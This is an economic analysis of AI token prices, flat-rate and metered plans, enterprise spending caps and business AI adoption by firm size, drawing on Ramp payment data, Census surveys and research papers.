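Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 and $0.40 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. At those prices, a firm that used Opus for 80 percent of its tokens and Haiku for the rest would have paid an average of $0.88 per million. Switching to 30 percent Opus and 70 percent Haiku would have cut that average by 34 percent, to $0.58, without any price change by Anthropic, but the firm would have been using a weaker model for much of its work.

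Caching also lowers the average price per token. Ramp found that businesses paid $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, against a list price of $3.00 for input. For example, a mix of 92% cached input at $0.30 per million tokens, 7% fresh input at $3 and 1% output at $15 would average $0.64 per million. Agents produce this sort of mix because they keep rereading the record of their own work. A firm that replaces short chats with long agent runs can therefore pay less per token but more per task.

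Kharazian told Roytburg that the average price fell up to September both because competition had forced developers to cut prices and because customers were trading down. Ramp had heard from companies that now steer staff away from frontier models by default. Those models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in early September, but that shift can explain only a small part of the fall in price. Even if every other token had been free, it would have lowered the average price by just 15 percent (45 ÷ 53 = 0.85). Over about the same weeks, the effective price fell 38 percent at OpenAI and 22 percent at Anthropic. The rest must reflect price cuts, more caching or moves between models of the same class. OpenAI, for instance, has cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent since launch.

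A price cut on the best model brings it within reach of firms that could not afford it before. That does not happen when other firms switch to cheaper models, but the switch is still encouraging for small firms. If companies with money to spend find the cheaper models good enough, a smaller rival loses less by using them too.

### List prices at the top and the bottom

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed its frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 80 times the per-token price of its cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same input and output prices as Fable, and OpenAI's September price list had the small GPT-6 Luna at the same price as Haiku. The last column of the table applies these prices to a million tokens of agent work in the proportions above, excluding the charge for storing text in the cache.

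| Model | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | A million tokens of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.14 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.02 |

Haiku's low price applies only to requests of up to 100,000 tokens, and longer requests cost five times as much. An agent whose requests grow by 2,000 tokens a step would exceed that limit after 50 steps.

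Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 closed models mostly kept their launch price for life, and that new versions came out at about the price of the old ones. Price cuts have now reached developers' top models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the previous version at $10 for input and $50 for output. The new model is better and costs 20 percent less. OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it lowered the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.40. OpenAI's cuts reduce the cost of the agent work in the table from $2.12 to $1.33, or 37 percent.

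### Why bills rise as prices fall

A firm's bill is the price per token, times the tokens each task uses, times the number of tasks. Suppose a firm pays $1.00 per million tokens and a task takes 200,000 tokens, so the task costs 20 cents. The price then falls by 40 percent, to $0.60, and the firm hands the task to an agent that uses ten times as many tokens. The task now takes 2 million tokens and costs $1.20, six times as much. The price would have had to fall by 90 percent to keep the bill the same. If the agent does well and the firm gives it twice as many tasks, the bill is twelve times the original.

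Ramp's records come close to this example. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the businesses connected to its tracking tool increased their token use elevenfold and their spending sixfold, which implies that the price per token fell by about 46 percent. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved during 2025 while token use grew by 450 percent, making the bill 2.75 times larger. Bain attributes the increase to upgrades to newer models and heavier use per query. Neither set of totals shows how much of the growth in token use came from longer tasks and how much from more tasks, and Ramp's may also include firms that connected during the period.

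The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Anthropic says its models from Opus 4.7 onwards may split the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens than older models. A customer who switched to a newer one at the same price per token could pay up to 35 percent more for the same work.

A larger bill can still be worth paying. The agent in the example costs $1.20, which is cheap for saving an employee an hour but expensive for tidying up an email. The OECD brief argues that, across the economy, falling token prices do not guarantee a lower cost of using AI, because the intensive use most likely to raise productivity also takes the most tokens.

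### Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that cheaper tokens are raising companies' total spending on AI in the same way, because companies respond by running more agents and automating more work.

Spending is price times quantity, so a cut in token prices raises spending only if the price elasticity of demand is above one. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price raises token use by 41 percent and cuts spending by 29 percent. At an elasticity of 1.11, it raises token use by 116 percent and spending by 8 percent.

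Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of 1.11, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the number of tokens sold by about 1.11%. Comparing prices and sales across different models would mislead, because better models cost more and also attract more use, so they studied open models that several companies host at different prices. Using about 32,500 daily records from OpenRouter, they measured how each host's token sales changed as its price moved relative to the others, allowing for speed and for lasting differences between hosts. Their estimate was 0.55 when they ignored differences between models, 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and 1.11 in the strictest version. The margin of error on the last figure runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one.

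The estimate probably overstates how much the whole market responds to lower prices. A buyer who moves to a cheaper host adds to that host's sales without using any more AI. OpenRouter's software also picks a host for many customers, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm. The paper concludes that cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. The estimate is less informative about longer periods, since a firm may need months to rebuild a process around cheaper AI. It also comes from a young, start-up-heavy group of app developers, and about half of the tokens were used for programming.

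Anthropic's own records suggest an even weaker response to price. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied business customers who buy Claude by the token and connect it to their own software. The most common tasks tended to cost more than the rarer ones, and price sensitivity was weak overall. Appel and colleagues infer that what the model can do, and what the automated task is worth, matter more than its cost. But the study compares different tasks at one time, not the same customers before and after a price change. Debugging software, for example, may be both expensive and popular because it is valuable. The records also exclude firms that the price had already put off, and they date from August 2025, before agents drove up bills in 2026.

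Slok's claim also rests on weaker evidence than it seems to. Rogelberg reports that spending on language models doubled from late 2025, citing an index from the data firm Silicon Data, but that index tracks the average price buyers pay per token, not their total spending. If it doubled while the price of any given model fell, buyers were moving to more expensive models, as they did on OpenRouter.

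Total spending has grown, but models were improving and agents were spreading at the same time, so cheaper tokens cannot explain all of the growth. Cheaper tokens do not always raise spending, and recently the link has looked weak. In the four weeks to 23 October 2026, the firms in Ramp's price data used 37 percent more tokens and spent 9 percent more. Kharazian reports that engineering teams, the largest buyers, were spending less than at their summer peak even though their usage was rising. In August, spending per employee among the heaviest users fell by almost a tenth as prices dropped, though Ramp noted that many engineers were on holiday and the figure recovered by October.

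### What the prices mean for access

In March 2023 the best available model, GPT-4, cost $30 per million input tokens, and the best model now costs $8. The price of matching GPT-4's ability fell 300-fold in less than two years. A firm that cannot afford today's best model can therefore expect to buy the same ability cheaply before long, but by then its richer competitors will be using better models.

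Du's estimates by price class show the same split. The price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. The method accounts for part of this contrast. Du counts a model as a flagship only if its input price is above $5 per million tokens, so Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4, would not qualify, however capable it is. The half-lives are also rough because the fitted curves explain less than a third of the variation in prices.

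How much a firm loses by not using the best models depends on its work. Demirer and colleagues found that most tokens on OpenRouter came from models well short of the best. Programmers used the most capable models on average, while customers with translation or legal work paid only about $0.17 per million input tokens. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, at half the price of Fable 5.2, for most everyday coding and office work. On one test of office work, graders slightly preferred Opus. But on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects from freelance workers, Fable completed 41 percent of the projects and Opus 21 percent.

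A small company that runs 1,000 jobs a month, each with a million tokens of fresh input and 100,000 of output, pays $150 a month with Haiku 5.5, if its requests are short enough for the lower price, and $12,000 with Fable 5.2. At $150, the token bill hardly affects whether AI is worth adopting, and the decision depends on the fixed cost of adoption, as it did for the small insurance broker. At $12,000, the company is spending about as much as it would on another employee or two, so it has to be confident of the return.

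Ordinary firms cannot buy access to some of the newest AI models at any price, and price indices cannot measure this gap. The OECD brief notes that Anthropic released its Mythos models only to selected companies, for cybersecurity reasons, and warns that such selective access can favour large incumbents.

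## What small teams and large companies pay for the same AI

Two firms can pay very different amounts for the same work from the same model, depending on whether they subscribe, pay by the token or negotiate a contract. In 2026, small teams often had the cheapest way to give their staff AI. If large firms got the best terms instead, AI could concentrate a market even while list prices fell.

### Plans on sale in late 2026

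Anthropic and OpenAI both sell flat-rate plans to smaller organisations and a different kind of contract to larger ones. The US prices in the table come from Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*, except the Enterprise seat price, which comes from the software vendor Runbear. The lower price in each range requires annual billing.

| Plan | Seats allowed | Monthly price per seat | What the price covers |
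|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Team | 2 to 150 | $20–25 standard, $100–125 premium | Use up to each member's limit |
| ChatGPT Business | 2 to 200 | $20–25 standard, $100–125 premium | Use up to each member's limit |
| Claude Enterprise | 20 or more | $20 | Access only; every token costs extra |

On both flat-rate plans, a premium seat allows five times as much use as a standard one. Members of a Claude team can't share unused allowance, but the company can buy credits so that anyone who reaches the limit can keep using it.

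A Claude Enterprise seat costs as much as the cheapest Team seat but includes no usage. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, customers pay for every token at standard API rates, the prices developers pay to use a model in their own programs. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* promises no limits on use. Anthropic no longer sells flat-rate Enterprise seats and will move companies that still have them to metered pricing at their next renewal. OpenAI's token-based Enterprise agreements charge "contracted rates", according to its *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, so the price depends on the contract.

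Flat-rate plans mainly cover work that employees do in the AI developer's own apps. A broker that wants its software to read incoming claims day and night has to buy tokens through the API, at the same list price as a larger rival. Anthropic gives Team customers monthly API credits, but *How is my Team plan bill calculated?* lists a maximum of $500 for the whole team, which five premium seats are enough to reach.

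### How much usage a subscription buys

To test what flat-rate plans are worth, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'The math doesn't work'* in Tom's Guide, the firm ran long coding tasks on each plan until it hit the weekly limit, then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at API rates. The $200-a-month ChatGPT plan provided about $14,000 of tokens a month, or 70 times its price. Anthropic's top plan provided about $8,000, or 40 times its price.

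Developers can afford to sell these plans because few customers use nearly that much. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI starts to lose money on its $200 plan when a customer uses 5.7 percent of the allowance, and Anthropic at about 10 percent. These thresholds depend on the cost of serving a token, which SemiAnalysis put at roughly a quarter of the API price, as the investor Haseeb Qureshi (2026) notes in *The Rise of the 149-Person Company*. At that rate, the full allowance of $14,000 in tokens costs OpenAI $3,500 to serve, and the $200 subscription covers 5.7 percent of that. If serving a token cost half the API price, OpenAI's threshold would be 2.9 percent.

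Ordinary heavy users get a smaller but still large discount. The programmer Simon Willison calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that his use of coding agents over 30 days would have cost $2,180 at API rates. He paid $200 for two $100 plans, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

At least one small firm has changed suppliers to get this discount. *Companies want the AI productivity boost, but not the big bills* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes Fellow, a Canadian software company with about 70 employees. In January 2026, Fellow began moving from Cursor, a coding tool that charges by the token, to subscriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff learned to plan their work around the usage limits, and the chief executive happily upgrades anyone who reaches one.

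### The 149-person company

Qureshi, a managing partner at the venture capital firm Dragonfly, argues that this pricing favours small companies strongly enough to change how founders run them. His main point is that a subscriber who has not reached the limit pays nothing for an additional token, while a metered company pays for each one.

Suppose an experiment with an agent uses $40 of tokens and has a one-in-five chance of saving $150. The expected saving is $30, so a company that pays per token loses $10 on average and should not try it. A small team with unused allowance on a flat-rate plan pays nothing extra and gains $30 on average. Under flat-rate pricing, the start-up, rather than the large company Jasani describes, can afford to fail repeatedly until it reaches its usage limit.

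Qureshi compares the margin on metered tokens to a tax on AI labour that large companies pay and start-ups do not. He puts the tax at 75 percent, the gross margin that SemiAnalysis estimated. Because that margin is a share of the price, the price is four times the cost, which is equivalent to a 300 percent tax on cost. He expects large companies to automate only the obvious tasks and lose sales to start-ups that automate more. He also expects founders to keep their companies below the size at which metering starts, much as French companies stay below 50 employees to avoid stricter labour rules.

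The extra cost of moving from Claude Team to Enterprise depends on how heavily staff use AI. Suppose a company has 150 Team seats, with 50 premium seats for engineers and 100 standard seats for everyone else. With annual billing, it pays $7,000 a month. Each engineer uses $1,200 of tokens a month at API rates, about as much as Willison used with Claude, and everyone else uses $20. If the company adds one more light user and has to move to Enterprise, it pays $3,020 a month for seats and $62,020 for tokens, about $58,000 more than before. If each engineer used only $200 of tokens, the increase would be about $8,000.

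Qureshi's threshold is off by one seat. Anthropic allows up to 150 seats on the Team plan, so the change comes at the 151st. More important, the limit counts seats, not employees. On the published terms, a company with 1,000 employees could buy flat-rate seats for 120 engineers. OpenAI has capped new ChatGPT Business subscriptions at 200 seats since 24 August 2026, two months after Qureshi's essay, so a company could also give some staff Claude and others ChatGPT. His prediction that fast-growing companies will cluster at 149 is plausible for Claude seats but much less so for employees.

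The advantage is also modest outside software. An engineer who gets $1,200 of tokens a month for $100 saves the company $13,200 a year, or about 7 percent of a $200,000 cost of employment. An office worker who uses $20 of tokens on a $20 seat saves it nothing. A start-up that grows past the limit pays the same price as a large company, so flat-rate plans help new firms challenge the leaders but do little to help them become as large. Qureshi accepts that developers may eventually charge everyone by usage.

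### What large customers can negotiate

Large customers can negotiate prices, but the agreements are private. Atonement Licensing, a software licensing consultancy, puts the typical price of ChatGPT Enterprise at $42 to $52 per seat for a customer that commits to 1,000 seats for three years. That is 13 to 30 percent below the reference price of $60, though such consultancies have an interest in advertising savings. Even if a large company also got 30 percent off its tokens, it would pay 70 percent of the API price, compared with the 9 percent Willison paid.

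Large customers can also get easier payment terms. A company that signs up for Claude Enterprise online buys its usage credits in advance, and when they run out, no one there can keep using Claude. A company that buys through Anthropic's sales team, as large ones tend to, gets an invoice after the month ends. In effect, Anthropic lends it a month's tokens, though small firms short of cash would value that loan more.

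Some suppliers also sell reserved capacity, where the customer pays in advance for a set amount of computing whether or not it uses it. For example, a reservation that costs $30,000 a month and can process up to $50,000 worth of tokens at metered prices would save money only if the customer used more than 60 percent of the capacity. A bank that serves customers around the clock might manage that, but an accountancy firm whose staff work 40 of the week's 168 hours would use at most 24 percent. Reserved capacity therefore suits firms with a large and steady flow of work, which are usually big.

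### Unequal service and competition law

Speed matters more with agents than with chat because an agent waits for the model at every step. A run of 300 steps takes 20 minutes if each response takes four seconds and 25 minutes if it takes five. Besanson and Celani (2026) argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* that a developer could hold back competitors that use its model, without changing any published price, by answering their requests more slowly, refusing more of them or keeping the newest features for its own products. Small, lasting handicaps would be hard for outsiders to detect and would gradually move customers to the developer's own products.

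The argument applies only if three conditions hold:

- The customer's product depends on the model and would be costly to move to another.
- The developer sells something that competes with that product.
- The developer can give some customers worse service than others.

Besanson and Celani propose that an auditor test for unequal service by sending similar requests from the developer's own product and from outside customers on the same contract tier, in the same region and under the same load. The auditor would flag a gap of more than about 15 percent in the slowest response times or the refusal rate if it lasted a week without a good reason. A gap can have an innocent cause, such as the developer's product running in the same building as the model. The essay reports no measurements of unequal service.

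The clearest case so far concerns access rather than speed. Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a rule modelled on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, the rule would bar unreasonable discrimination only among "similarly situated" users. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that existing US antitrust law is unlikely to address the problem.

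These proposals would do little for a small firm whose larger rival gets a better deal. A customer that spends $50 million a year and one that spends $5,000 are arguably not similarly situated, so a developer could still give the larger customer a discount or faster service.

### Why sellers offer different token budgets

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, model a seller that does not know how much each customer values AI and cannot see which tasks the customer uses it for. Extra tokens improve the result of any task, but by less and less. The three economists show that one number, θ, then captures a customer's whole demand:

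θ = (w₁^(1/(1−σ)) + w₂^(1/(1−σ)) + …)^(1−σ)

Each w is the value of one task, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the returns to extra tokens diminish. If σ is 0.5, a firm with four tasks of value 3 has the same θ as a firm with one task of value 6. Both get the same benefit from a given budget, so the seller needs to know only each firm's total demand.

The seller cannot observe θ either, so it offers a menu of token budgets and lets customers choose. In an invented example, a budget of X million tokens is worth θ × √(2X) dollars to a customer, a million tokens costs the seller $1, and customers' θ is spread evenly between 0 and 20. Under the most profitable menu, a customer with a θ above 10 buys a budget of X = (2θ − 20)² ÷ 2 for θ² − 100 dollars, and customers with a θ below 10 buy nothing.

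| θ | Tokens on the plan | Price | Price per million | Tokens the customer would buy at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 million | $300 | $1.50 | 200 million |
| 15 | 50 million | $125 | $2.50 | 112.5 million |
| 12 | 8 million | $44 | $5.50 | 72 million |
| 8 | none | – | – | 32 million |

The lightest users pay the most per token and buy far fewer tokens than they would if tokens were sold at cost. The seller limits the small plans because heavy users would otherwise switch to them from the expensive plan. Small firms can also have high demand, and a ten-person software house might have a higher θ than a building contractor with 500 staff.

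When a seller competes with cheap open models available at cost, light users switch to the open models, heavy users stay with the seller's better model, and the seller has to offer those in between a better deal to keep them. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin says that the uniform API price, with no volume discount, is what a seller would choose if it put growth ahead of profit. If so, discounts for heavy users may become more common as developers try to make money.

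Current prices only partly fit the theory. ChatGPT Business charges five times as much for five times the usage, so its heavier subscribers get no volume discount. The largest buyers of Claude, who pay API rates, also pay far more per token than a busy subscriber on a Team plan. In the model, every customer can choose any plan. But Anthropic can see how many seats a company needs and doesn't sell the Team plan to those that need more than 150, so it can charge large companies more without their switching to that plan.

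### From flat rates to metering

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, moved its AI assistant Copilot to metered pricing on 1 June 2026. Until then, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference and could not keep doing so.

A Copilot Business seat still costs $19 a month, but it now includes $19 of tokens at API rates. The subscription has become a prepayment at list price, except that it still covers the short code suggestions that appear as a programmer types, at no extra charge. Agent work with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $1.14 per million tokens, so $19 buys about 17 million tokens. Customers who used up their allowance could previously continue with a cheaper model, but now they must buy more tokens or stop work.

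Companies can share the included tokens among their staff. A ten-person team gets $190 worth a month, so one programmer can use $150 while the other nine use $4 each. With separate allowances, the heavy user would run out at $19. To ease the change, GitHub raised the included amount to $30 for existing Business customers until the end of August. It had paused self-service sign-ups to Copilot Business while it prepared for metering, and in late August it announced that they would reopen.

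Other sellers have moved in the same direction, though less abruptly. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), Anthropic let subscribers use outside agent tools such as OpenClaw again in May, but on a separate monthly credit. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, reported that Microsoft would meter the more demanding agent features in new Copilot Business subscriptions from 1 December. The seats cost $18 to $32, and the default cap on extra charges is about $40 per user per month. If flat-rate plans disappear, small teams will pay the same price per token as large companies, except for the discounts that large companies negotiate.

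### Why rich companies ration AI

In early 2026 some large companies pushed staff to use as many tokens as possible. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes a dashboard that an employee at Meta built to rank its heaviest users. It showed that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that one person used about 280 billion. At $1 per million tokens, that person's month would have cost $280,000. Employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by leaving agents to research for hours just to use up tokens. The dashboard closed two days after the press reported on it.

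By June the same companies were cutting back. Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T was limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Meta was restraining spending on AI tools and Amazon had scrapped its own leaderboard. Even modest spending per person adds up at that scale. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press that some clients have 20,000 developers, which at $200 each comes to $4 million a month (*AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending*, ABC News, 2026).

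Huang and colleagues interviewed more than 50 customers, mostly medium and large companies, and found no agreement on the right limit for AI spending. An aerospace manufacturer capped staff at $250 a month, a pharmaceutical company at $500, and the software companies Workday and Stripe at about $2,000. Some companies treat the limit as a guideline and only alert a manager when someone exceeds it. A travel company changed its default model from Claude Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, and an airline sets each project's token budget as a share of the project's expected revenue.

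Limits like these reflect a judgement about returns, since companies of this size could pay for more. A firm that can pay for tokens should keep buying them until an extra dollar of tokens brings in only a dollar. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber's $1,500 monthly cap came soon after one of its senior executives said AI was not yielding clear productivity gains for its cost. Employees who need more can ask for it, but most would never reach the cap. Anthropic puts average use of its coding agent at $150 to $250 per developer per month. Willison used $2,180 of tokens in a month for $200, so a programmer at a small firm on the right plans could use more AI than Uber allows by default and pay much less for it.

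The cuts are weaker evidence that AI is unprofitable. Staff who ran agents to climb a leaderboard used tokens they didn't need for work, so usage could fall after the leaderboards closed without any useful work stopping. Huang and colleagues blame poor incentives and lax oversight, not a lack of profitable uses. But they work at SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of AI spending, and they met many of their interviewees at an AI industry conference, where enthusiasts are likely to be over-represented.

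Reports of caps also cannot show whether small firms lack the money for AI, because the press covers a cap at Uber but not a ten-person agency that cancels two subscriptions when it runs short of cash.

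## Spending and usage records: which firms buy AI, and how much

Payment records cover the small firms the press ignores, and most of those firms spend very little on AI. In October 2026, according to Kharazian, the median business in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee per month. The median among the top 1 percent of firms by spending per employee was $10,200. The table compares these figures with the ones Ramp published in June.

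| Firms ranked by AI spending per employee | June 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | $7,449 | $10,200 | 37% |
| Top 10 percent | $611 | $801 | 31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |

The median firm's spending grew fastest, so the ratio of the top 1 percent's spending to the median firm's fell from 655 to 625. But the gap in dollars, which determine how much work a firm can hand to AI, widened from about $7,400 to $10,200 a month. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price for agent work, the median firm's extra $5 buys about 4 million tokens, and the top firms' extra $2,750 buys about 2.4 billion.

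In June, Ramp noted that even the top 1 percent spent less per employee than half an engineer's typical monthly salary. The October figure, $10,200 per employee, is about 61 percent of the monthly cost of an engineer whose employer pays $200,000 a year. That figure is an average over all staff, so if half of a firm's employees are engineers and they do nearly all the AI work, the firm spends about $20,400 a month on AI per engineer, more than it spends on the engineer.

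Some of that money pays for AI that runs inside a firm's product, rather than AI that its employees use in their work. A five-person start-up whose product runs on Claude buys tokens every time a customer uses the product, and those payments to Anthropic count towards its spending per employee.

### Who the heaviest spenders are

The 1 percent of businesses that provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers number only several hundred. On average, each spends nearly 400 times as much as a firm in the other 99 percent. Most have venture-capital backing, and Kharazian finds that heavy spending is not spreading beyond technology, finance and technical services. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service accounted for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June, but Kharazian thinks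 those teams may well make do with cheaper models.

Consolidation depends on gaps between firms in the same market, because those are the firms that take each other's customers. A restaurant that spends nothing on AI has little to fear from a software start-up that spends $10,200 per employee. The 625-fold gap between the top and the median mixes firms that never compete, so it exaggerates the gap between those that do. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that industry also matters much more than size in whether Ramp's customers pay for AI at all. Larger firms are more likely to pay than smaller ones, but the widest differences are between industries, with information companies, including software firms, the most likely to pay and hotels and restaurants the least.

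When two software companies of the same size compete, the difference in their AI spending may come down to investors. A start-up with $20 million of venture capital can go several years spending more on AI than it earns, while a rival funded only by its own revenue can't. Venture-backed firms are prominent among the top spenders, which suggests that access to capital explains very heavy spending better than size does.

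Even those firms need people to direct the AI. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reason that agents working around the clock would spread token use more evenly over the week than other business activity. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. They conclude that employees start and supervise most AI work during office hours. A well-funded firm that wants to take a rival's customers therefore still has to hire, which slows it down.

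### Large companies adopt more and use less per employee

Ramp's records show what firms pay, but OpenAI can also see how much they use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, from January 2024 to March 2026. It linked customers' accounts to a database of US public companies' finances, then compared the 417 companies that had usage records with 11,784 that had no ChatGPT Enterprise account. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, while the median non-adopter had 424 employees and $210 million.

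Larger firms were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise even within the same industry. Firms in the top quarter by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have adopted it than other firms in the same industry and year, and those in the top 5 percent were 11.3 points more likely. Without the comparison by industry, the gaps were 6.9 and 9.8 points.

The gap in ChatGPT Enterprise adoption between firms of different sizes is probably larger than measured. To protect commercial information, OpenAI included only a random sample of its public-company customers but kept every company without an account. This lowers the measured adoption rate for firms of all sizes and narrows the gaps between them.

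The gap in ChatGPT Enterprise adoption between larger and smaller public companies may overstate the gap in their AI use. Small organisations tend to buy ChatGPT Business, and Chatterji and colleagues left out companies they could match only to that or another OpenAI product. They also counted firms as non-adopters if they used Claude instead or if their staff used ChatGPT on personal accounts. If smaller public companies more often use AI in those ways, part of the size effect reflects how companies get AI rather than whether they use it.

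Among adopters, the relationship with size reverses. Larger companies had fewer messages, weekly users and output tokens per employee. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference in messages per active user was not. So the most likely reason is that a smaller share of a large company's staff use the product, while its users there are about as active as users elsewhere.

Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees has 600 weekly users and one with 50,000 employees has 10,000. If each user sends 40 messages a week, the small insurer sends 24 messages per employee and the large one sends 8. But the large insurer sends 400,000 messages in total and the small one 24,000, so the large one can spread the fixed cost of adoption over nearly 17 times as much use. Large companies therefore keep an advantage from their size despite lower use per employee, but they are not pulling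 ahead by giving each worker more AI, which was the main gap in the model by Firooz and colleagues.

The study also suggests that adopting AI involves a fixed cost on top of the price of the AI itself. Companies were more likely to adopt if they had accumulated more selling, general and administrative spending per employee by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chatterji and colleagues treat this spending as a sign of organisational skill, which may make firms better at finding uses for AI, training staff and redesigning work. When they excluded technology companies and other sectors that spend heavily on research, the link was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

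Early adopters have also increased their usage. Firms that had ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were producing about four times as many output tokens by March 2026. A firm that adopts late therefore starts further behind its rivals in usage than it would have a year earlier.

Within companies, AI spending is distributed very differently from chat use. In OpenAI's study, whose sample overwhelmingly reflects chat, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11 percent of weekly users at the average firm. At Ramp, where agents drive spending, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the classified total.

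### Census figures by firm size

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers firms of all sizes in every industry except farming. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the national share reporting AI use, which rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

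Willison (2026) calculated the rates by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaging over the six surveys up to 4 October. The table also shows each size group's share of US firms and jobs, from the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms that used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21–24% |
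| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Below 50 employees, AI adoption hardly varies with firm size. The rate was 23.3 percent for firms with one to four employees and 21.1 percent for those with five to nine. Allen notes that young firms, which are often small, are active users, and that adoption among the smallest firms is stronger than their size would predict. The largest group's rate is about twice that of the smallest, a modest difference compared with the gaps in spending. Adoption varies more by industry. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of information companies and about 14 percent of retailers used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

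A large firm is also more likely to answer yes simply because it has more people. If each employee independently has a probability p of using AI in a given fortnight, the chance that at least one person in a firm of n employees uses it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If every worker, whatever the firm's size, has an independent 2 percent chance of using AI, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent in a firm of five and 99 percent in a firm of 250. Reported adoption rates rise much less steeply with firm size, probably because respondents do not know about, or do not count, a colleague's occasional question to a chatbot. But this arithmetic must explain some of the gap between large and small firms.

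In the model by Firooz and colleagues, concentration falls once about 15 percent of firms use AI and smaller firms start to catch up. A national rate of 25 percent, compared with the 18 percent they used, looks well past that point. But the U.S. Census Bureau found that from December 2025 to May 2026, adoption rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. The smallest firms have gained since then, from under 20 percent in May to 23.3 percent, while the rate among firms with 250 or more employees has climbed from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent. Large firms are still adding to their lead, as the model predicts before concentration peaks.

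### Why Ramp's rate is more than twice as high

In October, 56.8 percent of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI, compared with about 25 percent in the Census survey. The wording of the Census question used to account for more of the gap. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and some respondents who used it for hiring or accounting said no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that the Census rate nearly doubled to 18 percent when the question changed to cover any business function. Ramp's rate was 46.6 percent at the time, so most of the gap remained.

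Firm size cannot explain the rest of the gap between the Ramp and Census figures. Even if every Ramp customer had 250 or more employees, the Census figures would imply an adoption rate of about 41 percent. Industry alone cannot explain it either, since only about 40 percent of information companies used AI in May. The Census rates that come close to Ramp's are the 50 to 60 percent that Bonney and colleagues found for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Either Ramp's customers are unusually keen on AI for their size and industry, or the survey still misses a good deal of use.

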